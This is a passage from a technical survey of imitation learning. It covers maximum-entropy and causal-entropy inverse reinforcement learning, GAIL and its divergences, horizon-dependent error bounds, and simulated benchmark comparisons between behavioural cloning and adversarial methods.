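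The policy is also ambiguous, because many policies usually share the same feature expectations (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021, *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) resolve this ambiguity by choosing the most spread-out distribution over trajectories that matches the expert's feature expectations. They measure spread by *entropy*, −Σ p(τ) log p(τ).

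Write f(τ) for the features of trajectory τ, summed over its steps, and R(τ) = w · f(τ) for its total reward. If the dynamics are deterministic, so that an action in a given state always has the same result, the solution is

$$p(\tau)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{\tau'}e^{R(\tau')} .$$

To derive it, attach a multiplier to each matching condition and set the derivative with respect to p(τ) to zero. This makes log p(τ) equal to w · f(τ) plus a constant, where w now stands for the multipliers. The weights can be fitted by maximum likelihood, and the gradient of the average log-likelihood is

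$$\nabla_w=\mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}[f(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[f(\tau)] .$$

Training therefore raises the weight of features that are more common in the expert's trajectories than in the model's, and lowers the weight of features that are less common. The method can learn to avoid a ditch that appears in no recording, because some of the model's trajectories end in the ditch at first and none of the expert's do, so training lowers the weight on ditches. A cloned policy doesn't get these bad examples to learn from.

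The model can match how drivers split around the obstacle without averaging the two sides. If 70 per cent of drivers pass on the right and the weight on passing right starts at zero, the model initially predicts an even split, and the gradient is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Training stops at a weight of log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, where the model passes on the right 70 per cent of the time. The reward is still partly ambiguous, since adding 10 to the reward of both sides doesn't change the model's predictions. But the all-zero reward no longer fits, because it predicts an even split.

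The sum Z is hard to compute directly because three actions and 100 steps give about 5 × 10⁴⁷ action sequences. Snoswell and colleagues compute the necessary sums exactly by passing partial totals forwards and backwards along the steps, in time proportional to the length of the longest demonstration. They found that the earlier published algorithms only approximated these sums. Their algorithm still requires the transition probabilities.

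A single reward also fits badly when the expert switches between methods. In *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020) watched people sort onions in a processing shed. The sorters sometimes picked up an onion to inspect it and sometimes rolled the onions to expose more of their surface, which was faster but less accurate. Their method groups the demonstrations and fits one reward to each group, without needing the number of groups in advance. In simulation, a robot arm reproduced both techniques with few mistakes, though one had room for improvement. The method handles a hidden choice that lasts for a whole demonstration, but it wouldn't help with the five-step pause at the drawer, where the missing information changes from step to step.

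### Three routes and label bias

Arora and colleagues also explain why the exponential should apply to whole trajectories. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a town. At the first fork, one branch leads to route A and the other to a second fork, between routes B and C.

An alternative model gives each *action* a probability proportional to the exponential of the best total reward still available after it. All the totals are equal here, so the model splits probability evenly at each fork, giving route A 50 per cent and routes B and C 25 per cent each. Losing probability at every fork, even when a route is no worse than the others, is called *label bias*. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

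Yet a policy that chooses one action at a time can produce the even split. It takes the shared branch with probability 2/3 and then picks B or C with equal probability. To find such a policy, work backwards from the end of the episode with

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)},$$

where r is the reward for one step and s′ is the next state. If each route is worth R, then V at the second fork is R + log 2, because two routes start there. The exponentials at the first fork are in the ratio 2 to 1, which gives the 2/3.

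Label bias distorts inferred rewards, which is a reason to prefer one model of reward over another but a poor reason to stop predicting single actions. If a third of the recorded drives take each route, the local model can explain the traffic at the first fork only by adding log 2, about 0.69, to the reward of B and C. Cloning avoids this problem because it infers no reward. Two thirds of the recordings take the shared branch, so it learns to take that branch with probability 2/3. If real drivers choose each branch with equal probability at every fork, then the split of 50, 25 and 25 percent is correct, and the trajectory model has to infer a difference in reward that doesn't exist.

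### When the outcome is partly luck

If the dynamics are random, the 2008 model multiplies e^R(τ) by the probabilities of the transitions. Snoswell and colleagues note that this formula came from a heuristic argument, and they give a rigorous derivation. Among the distributions that match the expert's features, the model's distribution is the closest in KL divergence to the one that the dynamics alone would produce. It can still imply transition probabilities that differ from the true ones.

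Suppose a driver chooses between a motorway with a reward of 0 and a mountain pass, where the reward is 2 in clear weather and −2 in snow, each with probability one half. The three outcomes have the weights

$$\text{motorway: } 1,\qquad \text{pass, clear: } \tfrac12e^{2}\approx3.69,\qquad \text{pass, snow: } \tfrac12e^{-2}\approx0.07 .$$

After normalisation, the driver takes the pass in 79 per cent of drives and finds clear weather in 98 per cent of those. No policy can produce these frequencies, because a driver can't choose the weather.

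Brian Ziebart, Drew Bagnell and Anind Dey corrected this in 2010 with *causal entropy*, which adds up the entropy of each action given the current state and leaves out the environment's randomness. In the recursion above, Q(s, a) becomes the immediate reward plus the *average* of V(s′) over the possible next states. The earlier formula in effect averages e^V(s′) and then takes the logarithm, which gives lucky outcomes too much weight. Both roads have an expected reward of 0, so the driver now picks each half of the time.

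### A game between a policy and a classifier

Ho and Ermon asked what policy comes out at the end if inverse reinforcement learning may use any reward function at all. They work with costs, which are negative rewards, and with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that multiplies the weight of each later step. The occupancy ρ_π(s, a) is then the discounted number of visits that policy π makes to each state-action pair. Its average total cost is the sum of ρ_π(s, a) c(s, a), so inverse reinforcement learning with causal entropy H(π) solves

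$$\max_c\;\min_\pi\;\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\big[\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big]-H(\pi),$$

where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy. Wherever the learner goes more often than the expert, a higher cost makes the learner look worse, and wherever it goes less often, a lower cost does. With no limit on the costs, the only way to keep this sum from growing without bound is to match the expert's occupancy everywhere. Ho and Ermon prove that this is exactly the policy that results. In the language of optimisation, the costs are the multipliers for the condition ρ_π = ρ_E. A learner that only wants to imitate can therefore aim at the occupancy directly and skip the reward.

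An exact match is the wrong target when the recordings are few, because most pairs then have an observed occupancy of zero and the learner could never visit them. Ho and Ermon choose a softer penalty that turns the problem into a game with a classifier D, whose output is between 0 and 1:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_D\;\;\sum_{s,a}\Big[\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\log D(s,a)+\rho_E(s,a)\,\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big]-\lambda H(\pi).$$

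The constant λ sets the weight on randomness in the objective. The best classifier is D = ρ_π/(ρ_π + ρ_E), and log D serves as the policy's cost. If the learner visits a state-action pair three times as often as the expert does, D is 0.75 and the cost is −0.29. At equal rates the cost is −0.69, and at a third of the expert's rate it is −1.39. Because the learner minimises this cost, it shifts towards pairs it visits less often than the expert does.

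In each round of this method, GAIL, the learner first runs its policy. The classifier then takes a gradient step to better distinguish the new state-action pairs from the expert's. Finally, the learner updates its policy with a reinforcement learning step on the cost log D, using trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one step.

GAIL addresses drift directly. State-action pairs that the expert never visits get D = 1 and a cost of 0, the highest possible, so a learner that drifts away from the expert's behavior incurs this cost at every step until it returns. The cost doesn't indicate how to return, because it is the same for all such pairs. Ho and Ermon write that GAIL explores randomly to find actions that bring the learner's occupancy measure closer to the expert's, whereas DAgger can ask the expert.

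GAIL also deals with averaging at the obstacle, because driving straight at it is a state-action pair that no expert visited. But the classifier scores one pair at a time, so GAIL compares only the policies' overall occupancy, which is a weaker test than comparing whole trajectories. In the earlier example of the expert who taps a table twice with the same hand, a memoryless learner that switches hands half the time has exactly the expert's occupancy, so the classifier can't distinguish the two.

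The formula makes every cost negative, so if the sum stops when an episode ends, each additional step lowers the learner's total cost. In a walking task where a fall ends the episode, this rewards the learner for staying upright whether or not it walks like the expert.

### Covering both sides or settling on one

With the best classifier, GAIL's penalty equals the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the two occupancies, up to a constant. This divergence is the sum of the KL divergences from each occupancy to an equal mixture of the two. Ho and Ermon show that other classification losses lead to other divergences, which raises the question of which one to use.

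The choice matters most when the policy can't represent what the expert does. Suppose the expert's steering at the obstacle has two narrow peaks, at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the learner's policy has to be a single bell curve. The curve could be broad, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 1, or narrow, fitting the right-hand peak. The approximate divergences are as follows.

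| Divergence to minimise | Broad curve over both peaks | Narrow curve on one peak |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the expert to the learner | 1.6 | 99 |
| KL from the learner to the expert | 18 | 0.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The first row is the direction that log-loss cloning minimises. It severely penalises giving almost no probability to something the expert did, so the learner covers both peaks and puts most of its probability in the gap between them. The second row penalises doing what the expert wouldn't, so the learner settles on one side, which is why Ke and colleagues favour this direction for their racing driver. The car gets past the obstacle, but always on the same side, which is a drawback only if the variety matters. Minimising Jensen–Shannon also leads the learner to one side in this example. If the policy can represent both peaks, all three divergences are zero for a perfect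 copy, and the choice of direction matters much less.

As with the divergences between trajectories, the directions also differ in whose states they average over. Write d_E and d_π for how often the expert and the learner visit each state, rescaled along with the occupancies so that they sum to 1. The divergence from the expert's occupancy to the learner's splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\|\rho_\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(d_E\|d_\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

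The KL divergence from the expert's state-action distribution to the learner's has two parts. The first is what occupancy matching adds to cloning, a penalty for failing to reach the states the expert visits. The second is the cloning objective, averaged over the expert's states. In the other direction, both parts are averaged over the learner's states, and the divergence is infinite if the learner ever does something the expert never does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages over both sets of states and never exceeds 2 log 2, or about 1.39.

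### Does matching occupancies remove a factor of the horizon?

In 2021 Gokul Swamy and colleagues analysed many imitation methods as forms of *moment matching*, in which the learner tries to match the expert's average for every function in a class. Feature matching uses a fixed list of functions, and GAIL uses every function its classifier can express. If the true reward belongs to the class, and no function's per-step average differs by more than ε between learner and expert, the learner's total reward over H steps falls short of the expert's by at most Hε, because total reward is a sum of per-step averages.

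Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, compare this with cloning in the discounted setting, where 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of the horizon. If cloning reaches an average KL divergence of ε on the expert's states, its shortfall is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where R_max is the largest reward for one step. They give an example in which the square of the horizon can't be avoided. If GAIL brings the divergence between occupancies down to ε, its shortfall is of order √ε/(1 − γ). Going from an effective horizon of 100 to one of 1,000 therefore multiplies cloning's bound by 100 and GAIL's by 10.

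However, the two ε's measure different things. The earlier policy that errs on one step in 1,000 and never recovers loses about 368 steps of reward on a 1,000-step drive. Its training error is only 0.001, but its per-step reward, averaged over its own drives, is 0.368 below the expert's, so the moment-matching bound also gives a shortfall of at least 368. The compounding is now part of the quantity that training is meant to reduce. This is an advantage because training can detect it, but that quantity is also much harder to make small. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show GAIL to be better overall.

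The comparison also depends on the amount of data. For a deterministic expert and m recorded state-action pairs, the bound on cloning's shortfall is of order H²/m, where H = 1/(1 − γ), leaving out constants and the sizes of the policy and classifier classes. The sampling error in GAIL's distance typically shrinks only as 1/√m, so the bound on its shortfall is of order H/√m. With H = 100, the two bounds are equal at 10,000 pairs. With 1,000 pairs they are 10 for cloning and 3.2 for GAIL, and with 100,000 they are 0.1 and 0.32. These are upper bounds that treat the pairs as independent draws, but they suggest that occupancy matching helps most when demonstrations are scarce.

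Xu and colleagues also find that a simple classifier generalises better from limited data, but a rich one is needed to detect every difference that could affect the reward.

Counting whole drives narrows the gap further. Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning grows only in proportion to H when one policy is used at every step, and their lower bound shows that no method can do better in general. Rollouts don't help in the snow example behind that lower bound, because driving on snow doesn't reveal how the expert would drive on it. They help when the learner doesn't know something about the road. For example, a short drive on the trough-shaped road can distinguish the policies u = 0.2x + 0.01 and u = −0.2x + 0.01, which the recordings can't.

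### Rolling the policy forward during training

Training can include rollouts without a classifier or a reward. Di Marzo, Ramírez Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-CONDOR*, use a *multi-step rollout loss* to teach a robot arm a motion. Their policy f takes a position and gives a velocity. Training starts from a recorded position x₀, moves forward under the policy's own velocities in time steps of Δt, and measures how far the result strays from the recording over T steps:

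$$\hat x_0=x_0,\qquad \hat x_t=\hat x_{t-1}+\Delta t\,f(\hat x_{t-1}),\qquad \text{loss}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|x_t-\hat x_t\|^2 .$$

After the first step, the policy acts on positions it produced itself. An early error therefore changes the later inputs, and the loss includes the effects of that change.

The same loss would distinguish the bad policy from the good one on the trough-shaped road, if the designer knew that the road obeys x' = 0.9x + u and used a long enough rollout. Over one step from the centre, both policies have a squared error of 0.0001. Over ten steps, the average is 0.0079 for the bad policy and 0.0007 for the good one, so training would move the policy away from the dangerous slope.

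Di Marzo and colleagues need no separate model of the arm, because they can calculate the next position directly from the velocity. This works only if the arm's controller delivers the velocity that the policy outputs and only position matters. For a task such as inserting a peg, the rollout would also have to predict contact forces.

Minimizing squared distance over whole trajectories does not resolve action ambiguity. If one recording passes the obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right from the same starting point, the single path with the smallest average squared distance to both goes through the obstacle, because the loss now averages trajectories instead of actions. Whatever the loss, a deterministic policy that sees only the position can't follow both recordings.

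In *Multi-CONDOR*, the starting position determines which of several goals the arm moves towards. Additional losses shape the motion so that every start leads towards one of the goals, such as the two handles of a container. Between the goals is an unstable point, where a small disturbance can send the arm either way. On hand-drawn two-dimensional motions with three goals, all the tested starts ended near a goal, while a rival method, StableNODE, missed from 7.29 per cent of them. This comparison isn't evidence for rollout losses as such, because StableNODE also trains on the trajectories it generates, using a distance that compares their shape and ignores their timing.

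### Training against a moving target

Unlike cloning, adversarial methods have no fixed quantity that decreases as training proceeds, because the policy's loss comes from a classifier that changes every round. A toy game shows how this can prevent convergence. Let x be the learner's mismatch and y the classifier's weight on it. The learner changes x to reduce xy, the classifier changes y to increase it, and the solution is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, every round multiplies their distance from the solution by √1.01, and after 100 rounds they are 64 per cent further away than at the start. If they take turns, as in GAIL, they circle the solution without reaching it.

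Some features of real training damp the circling. Ho and Ermon use TRPO because noisy gradient estimates could otherwise change the policy too much in one round, and the entropy term can also steady the game. The older feature-matching methods are easier to train because the worst-case weights have a simple formula. They point along the difference between the learner's and the expert's feature expectations, so no classifier has to be trained. However, these methods depend on well-chosen features. Methods that do train a classifier also have a statistical problem, since a good score against a weak classifier doesn't guarantee a small divergence. Xu and colleagues cite a result that the Jensen–Shannon divergence itself may not generalise even with sufficient samples, so they instead analyse the distance that a limited classifier can measure.

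### What rollouts require, and what remains without them

GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. Ho and Ermon report that it used about as much as TRPO had needed to train the expert from the true reward. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but a real car would have to make its mistakes on a real road. Gammelli and colleagues give avoiding such exploration as one reason to learn from demonstrations. Ho and Ermon suggest starting from a cloned policy to reduce the interaction GAIL needs, since cloning itself requires none.

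A learned model of the environment could replace the real one, but such models are usually trained to predict the next state from the current state and action. Xu and colleagues point out that this is also behavioral cloning, with the environment as the expert. The model's errors compound over a simulated drive, so the error in a policy's estimated reward can grow with the square of the horizon. They prove that this error grows only linearly if the model is trained adversarially to match the real distribution of states, actions and next states. The training data must still cover the states the learner will visit.

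Occupancy matching loses most of its advantage if the learner has only the expert's recordings. Training the classifier requires the learner's state-action pairs, but the only states available are the expert's. Using the learner's actions in those states means comparing d_E(s)π(a | s) with d_E(s)π_E(a | s), which differ only in the actions taken in the expert's states. Occupancy matching then reduces to cloning with a different divergence. The choice of divergence can still help with ambiguous actions, as it did for the single bell curve, but it can't show whether the learner drifts away from the expert's states.

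Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound for lookup tables also applies to learners that practise for N episodes, so even a modest amount of practice is not enough to beat it in the worst case. Their algorithm could beat the bound only because it knew the transition probabilities.

Scoring whole trajectories without rollouts still has one proven advantage, which is that the ρ-estimator resists misspecification. Rohatgi and colleagues consider the ρ-estimator impractical, however. Recordings from other drivers can also replace some practice. Although a clumsy driver's recordings are poor examples to imitate, they show what the car does near the ditch, and a learner can use them to work out which actions lead back to the expert's path.

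## Simulated benchmarks: does error grow with the horizon, and does trajectory matching help?

Games and simulated robots are useful for studying these questions because an experimenter can run the learner thousands of times and measure the reward, which the learner never sees. In two early sets of experiments, cloning did much worse than other methods. Later work traced part of that result to how the experimenters prepared the demonstrations and trained the cloned policy.

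### The early comparisons

DAgger's first tests, circulated in 2010 and published in 2011, used two video games. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) used the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A person steered with a joystick. The learner computed a steering value five times a second from a weighted sum of the colour values in a 25 × 19 pixel image. Each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled steps.

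Training the cloned policy on more expert laps didn't make it fall less often, because the laps were all very similar and showed little about how to recover from a mistake. After five rounds of training, DAgger's policy almost never fell, and after fifteen it never did. SMILe, an earlier interactive method, still fell about twice a lap after twenty rounds.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. DAgger's policy travelled about 3,000 units on average in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Cloning again stopped improving with more expert data. The cloned Mario often stood against an obstacle without jumping, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one.

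Both learners were linear, so they were unlikely to match a person or a planner, which cloning's best guarantees require. The Mario learner's inputs also included Mario's last six actions, so some of its poor performance may have come from the copycat problem rather than drift. DAgger's labels help with both problems, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Ross and colleagues' third test showed much smaller differences. The learner read handwritten words one letter at a time, with its guess for the previous letter as an extra input. It got 82 per cent of letters right without that input, 83.6 per cent when it trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5 per cent with DAgger. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, and the words average about eight letters, so errors have little chance to compound.

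Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning in 2016 on nine simulated tasks, six of them in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning. Cloning used 70 per cent of the recorded state-action pairs for training and the rest to decide when to stop training. The table gives average rewards on five of the tasks for the smallest and largest sets of demonstrations.

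| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
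| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

GAIL's lead over cloning is very large with few demonstrations and mostly shrinks as their number increases. Cloning did better on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. Adding a bonus for randomness narrowed that gap but didn't reverse it.

Practice in the environment wasn't enough by itself. An older feature-matching method had as much practice as GAIL. It matched the expert on Hopper with four demonstrations, but on Ant, a four-legged robot, it scored −2,053, far below a random policy's −70.

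GAIL used 25 million steps of practice on Hopper (500 rounds of 50,000 steps) and 75 million on Humanoid. The four Hopper demonstrations together contained about 200 state-action pairs, and cloning trained on about 140 of those.

### Demonstrations with the middle taken out

A full episode in these locomotion tasks can last 1,000 steps, but each of Ho and Ermon's demonstrations had only about 50 state-action pairs, or one for every twenty steps. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking ValueDice* that such datasets consist of scattered steps taken from longer trajectories.

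Thinning hurts cloning much more than GAIL. A lookup table that starts exactly where the expert started has the expert's action for the first step but not for the next nineteen. A neural network can interpolate, but it has less data to work from than the full recording would provide. GAIL's classifier scores one state-action pair at a time, so scattered pairs still show where the expert goes, and the learner learns by practice how to get from one to the next.

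Li and colleagues started from a puzzling result for ValueDICE, an occupancy-matching method that can train on recordings alone. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) introduced the method and reported that it did well with very few demonstrations, when cloning usually failed to recover the expert's policy. With ten demonstrations, cloning recovered it too. ValueDICE's advantage with few demonstrations was puzzling because occupancy matching loses most of its advantage over cloning when the learner can't practise.

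When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with one complete trajectory, cloning did well early in training and then got worse, which is a sign of overfitting. After they added weight decay, a small penalty on large network weights, cloning came close to the expert and matched ValueDICE. ValueDICE already had its own penalty and did poorly without it. ValueDICE still beat unregularised cloning when they set its discount factor to zero, which removes later states from the objective, so accounting for those states can't explain its advantage.

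They also changed the cloned policy. The original baseline predicted both an average action and a spread from shared network layers, which they found hurt its performance badly. They trained theirs to predict a single action, using squared loss. So the result of a comparison can depend on details of the cloning baseline that have nothing to do with trajectories.

Why should one trajectory be enough? In MuJoCo's locomotion tasks, the same action in the same state has practically the same result every time, and episodes start from a narrow range of states. Take a lookup-table learner with m complete demonstrations and K possible starting states. If it starts in a recorded state, it copies the first action, reaches the recorded second state, and so on to the end. It can fail only from a starting state that no demonstration covers. The chance of that is at most about K/m, by the same argument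 as for Rajaraman and colleagues' tables, and the failure costs at most H. The shortfall is therefore at most of order

$$\frac{KH}{m},$$

which grows in proportion to the horizon. With random transitions, a gust can push the learner off the recorded path at any step, and the worst case goes back to H².

Li and colleagues' experiments show that compounding errors needn't ruin a cloned policy on these tasks if the trajectories are complete. They conclude that cloning then has no compounding errors at all, which goes too far, because a simulated robot's joint forces are continuous and the learner never copies them exactly. The kind of demonstration also mattered a lot. With one complete trajectory, ValueDICE learned about as well without practice as with it. With ten thinned trajectories, it failed even with practice, while an adversarial method called Discriminator-Actor-Critic still worked.

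Thinned data are a poor test of compounding error because they lack information that an ordinary recording contains, though they are fair for someone whose recordings have gaps.

### Making the episodes longer

None of these experiments varies the horizon, so they can't show how error grows with it. Foster and colleagues varied it on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for moving to the right, and on the Atari game BeamRider. For each horizon, they recorded a trained network as the expert, then trained a second network from scratch on the recordings with log loss. Both networks had the same design, so the learner could represent the expert's policy. On Walker2d, they also made the expert deterministic by always using its average action.

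They rescaled the rewards so that the expert averaged at most 1 per episode at every horizon H. On this scale, the older quadratic bound allows the shortfall to grow in proportion to H, while their theorem predicts no growth. The shortfall didn't increase significantly with H on Walker2d, and it fell slightly on BeamRider.

The earlier policy, which errs at random on one step in 1,000 and never recovers, would have a rescaled shortfall of 0.049 for 100 steps and 0.37 for 1,000. For the curve to stay flat at 0.049, the policy's error rate would have to drop to about one in 10,000 at the longer horizon. Such a drop is plausible because, with the same number of episodes, the longer ones contain ten times as many labelled steps.

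In two other tasks, the shortfall did rise with the horizon, mildly in a car game with obstacles and clearly in a task where the learner had to close a series of brackets in the right order. In the bracket task, the expert networks' weights also grew with the horizon, which Foster and colleagues take as a sign that longer sequences require a more complex policy. Their theorem allows for this kind of growth.

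The flat curves are good evidence that cloning's error doesn't always grow with the square of the horizon, but they are weaker evidence about tasks where the theory predicts errors to compound. Foster and colleagues chose Walker2d and BeamRider because a longer episode doesn't make the task harder. A walking robot repeats its stride, so extra steps mostly bring it back to familiar states, whereas a robot assembling a chair keeps reaching new ones. Good performance by a walker trained on many demonstrations is also consistent with the exponential lower bounds, which apply to specially built systems.

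After rescaling, a policy that falls over almost immediately at every horizon also produces a flat curve, because its shortfall stays near 1. The curves therefore test whether error grows with the horizon only when the learner has enough demonstrations to do reasonably well.

### Small changes in the weights, large changes in the reward

Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, deliberately made cloning easy and found that errors still compounded severely. They recorded 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each from a deterministic expert and trained on 900 of them. The transitions were also deterministic, and the learner's network was larger than the expert's. They tested the policy at many points during training, always from the same 20 starting states.

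On Walker2d, the validation loss fell smoothly while the reward jumped up and down, even between consecutive updates. Over a short stretch of training, the reward varied by more than half of the maximum, while the loss varied by less than 1 per cent of its range. In many pairs of checkpoints (saved versions of the network), the one with the lower loss earned less reward.

They took a good checkpoint and moved its weights by small amounts in two directions that training might have taken. Good and bad policies were close together in this region, although the loss changed gradually across it.

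They attribute the swings to noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small random batch of examples, 32 in this case. The noise barely affects how well the policy predicts single actions, but running the policy for 1,000 steps amplifies it. The swings continued when they supplied fresh expert trajectories at every update, so a shortage of data wasn't the cause. Larger networks, a different architecture and standard regularisation didn't remove the swings. Bigger batches and smaller learning rates helped, but they slowed training or required more computation.

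A cheap remedy worked much better. Alongside the current weights θ, the program keeps a running average θ̃, and after each update it sets

$$\tilde\theta \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\tilde\theta+\gamma\,\theta .$$

The averaged network is the one that acts. This greatly reduced the swings on Walker2d and never lowered performance in their tests.

They explain the effect with a reward that has a cliff edge. In an invented example, a policy has a single weight θ whose best value is 0, the loss is θ²/2, and each update has a learning rate of 0.1 and gradient noise with standard deviation 1. The weight keeps varying around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.23. If the robot falls whenever the weight is more than 0.2 from 0, it falls at 38 per cent of checkpoints. Yet the average loss is only 0.026, which is negligible compared with the starting loss of 50 if training began at θ = 10. Averaging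 the weight with γ = 0.001 reduces its standard deviation to about 0.022, so the robot would fall only if the averaged weight were about nine standard deviations from 0.

These results qualify the claim that cloning has no compounding errors on deterministic tasks. They don't show that compounding errors are always serious, because the swings were much milder on Ant and Humanoid, even though Humanoid has many more dimensions. The learners also received their own previous action as an input, which may have made the policies more sensitive. The same addition caused causal confusion in de Haan and colleagues' tests.

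There is some evidence that better coverage also helps. In what they call a small anecdotal exploration, Block and colleagues found that adding noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations shrank the swings considerably, which fits the proofs about noisy demonstrations. Adding noise to the recordings afterwards didn't help.

The swings cast some doubt on one result in Ho and Ermon's tables. On their version of Walker2d, cloning scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations, 1,264 with 18 and 1,600 with 25. More data shouldn't make a policy that much worse. For this task, Ho and Ermon averaged over 50 episodes but not over several trained policies, and they stopped training according to validation error, which Block and colleagues found to be a poor guide to reward. The 5,947 may have come from a lucky checkpoint, or the other two scores from unlucky ones.

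### Comparisons from 2025

*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) compares methods on MuJoCo tasks with one expert trajectory. Cloning performed worst, behind GAIL and methods that infer a reward, which the paper attributes to the limited data. But Li and colleagues came close to expert performance by regularising a policy cloned from a single complete trajectory. The 2025 result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the trajectory was sampled and how carefully the cloned policy was tuned.

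*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses 64 expert trajectories to compare cloning, GAIL, the newer adversarial method OPT-AIL, and its own MB-AIL, which also learns a model of the environment. MB-AIL roughly matched the best of the other methods on Hopper and Walker2d, and did significantly better than all of them on Humanoid. Each result is an average over only three training runs.

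The clearest gain is in the amount of practice needed to reach the best performance.

| Task | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 210,000 steps | 60,000 steps |
| Walker2d | 320,000 steps | 120,000 steps |
| Humanoid | 220,000 steps | 90,000 steps |

GAIL used 25 million steps on Hopper in 2016, about 400 times MB-AIL's 60,000, though the two experiments used different experts and different numbers of demonstrations. This difference supports the suggestion that a learned model can replace much of the practice. Because trajectory matching can need so many steps, it is much more attractive where a simulator is available. On a physical robot, even 60,000 steps at ten a second would take 100 minutes of continuous running, including falls.

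### What a fair test must hold fixed

Giving every method the same demonstrations isn't enough for a fair comparison, because cloning uses no practice. If each of the 64 trajectories lasted 1,000 steps, they would contain 64,000 expert steps, about as many as MB-AIL's practice steps on Hopper. If demonstrations are as easy to collect as practice, the relevant comparison is between MB-AIL and cloning trained on about 124 trajectories, but if practice in a simulator is easy and expert demonstrations are hard to get, cloning should be trained on 64. Plotting reward against both the number of demonstrations and the amount of practice would cover both cases.

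The rule for choosing a checkpoint must also be the same for every method, and it can use the true reward only if every learner is allowed to. Suppose a policy's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between half and all of the expert's, depending on the checkpoint. The last checkpoint then averages 75 per cent of the expert's reward, and the best of ten averages about 95 per cent. An experimenter who reports the last checkpoint for cloning and the best for a rival would find that the rival is ahead by about 20 points, even if the two methods are identical. Weight averaging reduces this risk. Each method should have it, along with its own tuned regularisation and several training runs.

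Li and colleagues ask for benchmarks with random transitions and more varied starting states, which would stop a policy from succeeding by replaying a recording. Benchmarks should also report results separately for complete and thinned demonstrations, and for policies that can represent the expert, such as Foster and colleagues' matched networks, and those that can't, such as Ross and colleagues' linear learners.

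The effect of the horizon can also depend on whether an experiment fixes the number of episodes or the total number of labelled steps. Foster and colleagues fixed the number of episodes, so longer episodes came with more labelled steps. In that case their bound, with the total reward rescaled to 1, doesn't depend on the horizon. But if the total is fixed at 100,000 steps, the data could be 1,000 episodes of 100 steps or 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, and the bound is ten times as large for the longer episodes.

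## Do robot policies need to represent several actions?

Many recent robot policies are generative models, which can produce different actions for the same observation. Researchers have often credited their success to this ability, because human demonstrations are ambiguous and a policy trained with squared loss to output a single action will average the alternatives. As with the simulated benchmarks, the evidence depends heavily on which version of ordinary cloning the newer methods were compared with.

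### Keeping left and right apart

*Behavior Transformers* (Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues, 2022) splits each recorded action into a coarse choice and a fine correction. A clustering algorithm first finds a fixed number of representative actions, or centres, in the recordings. At the obstacle these might be −1 and +1, so a recorded steering value of 0.93 becomes the centre +1 and an offset of −0.07. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then takes the last few observations and outputs a probability and an offset for each centre. It is trained with a variant of log loss for the centre and squared loss for the offset. The squared loss applies only to the offset for the correct centre, so it averages only among actions near that centre. To act, the policy samples a centre and adds its offset.

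Implicit behavioural cloning, which Pete Florence and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a network to score actions instead of outputting one. The score, called the *energy*, is low for actions that the expert would take, and the policy searches for the action with the lowest energy. Suppose the car is x metres right of centre and the energy of steering by u is (u² − 1)² − xu. For small x, this has two minima, near u = −1 and u = +1, and the sign of x determines which is lower. A smooth energy function can therefore give a policy that jumps from left to right without steering straight ahead in between.

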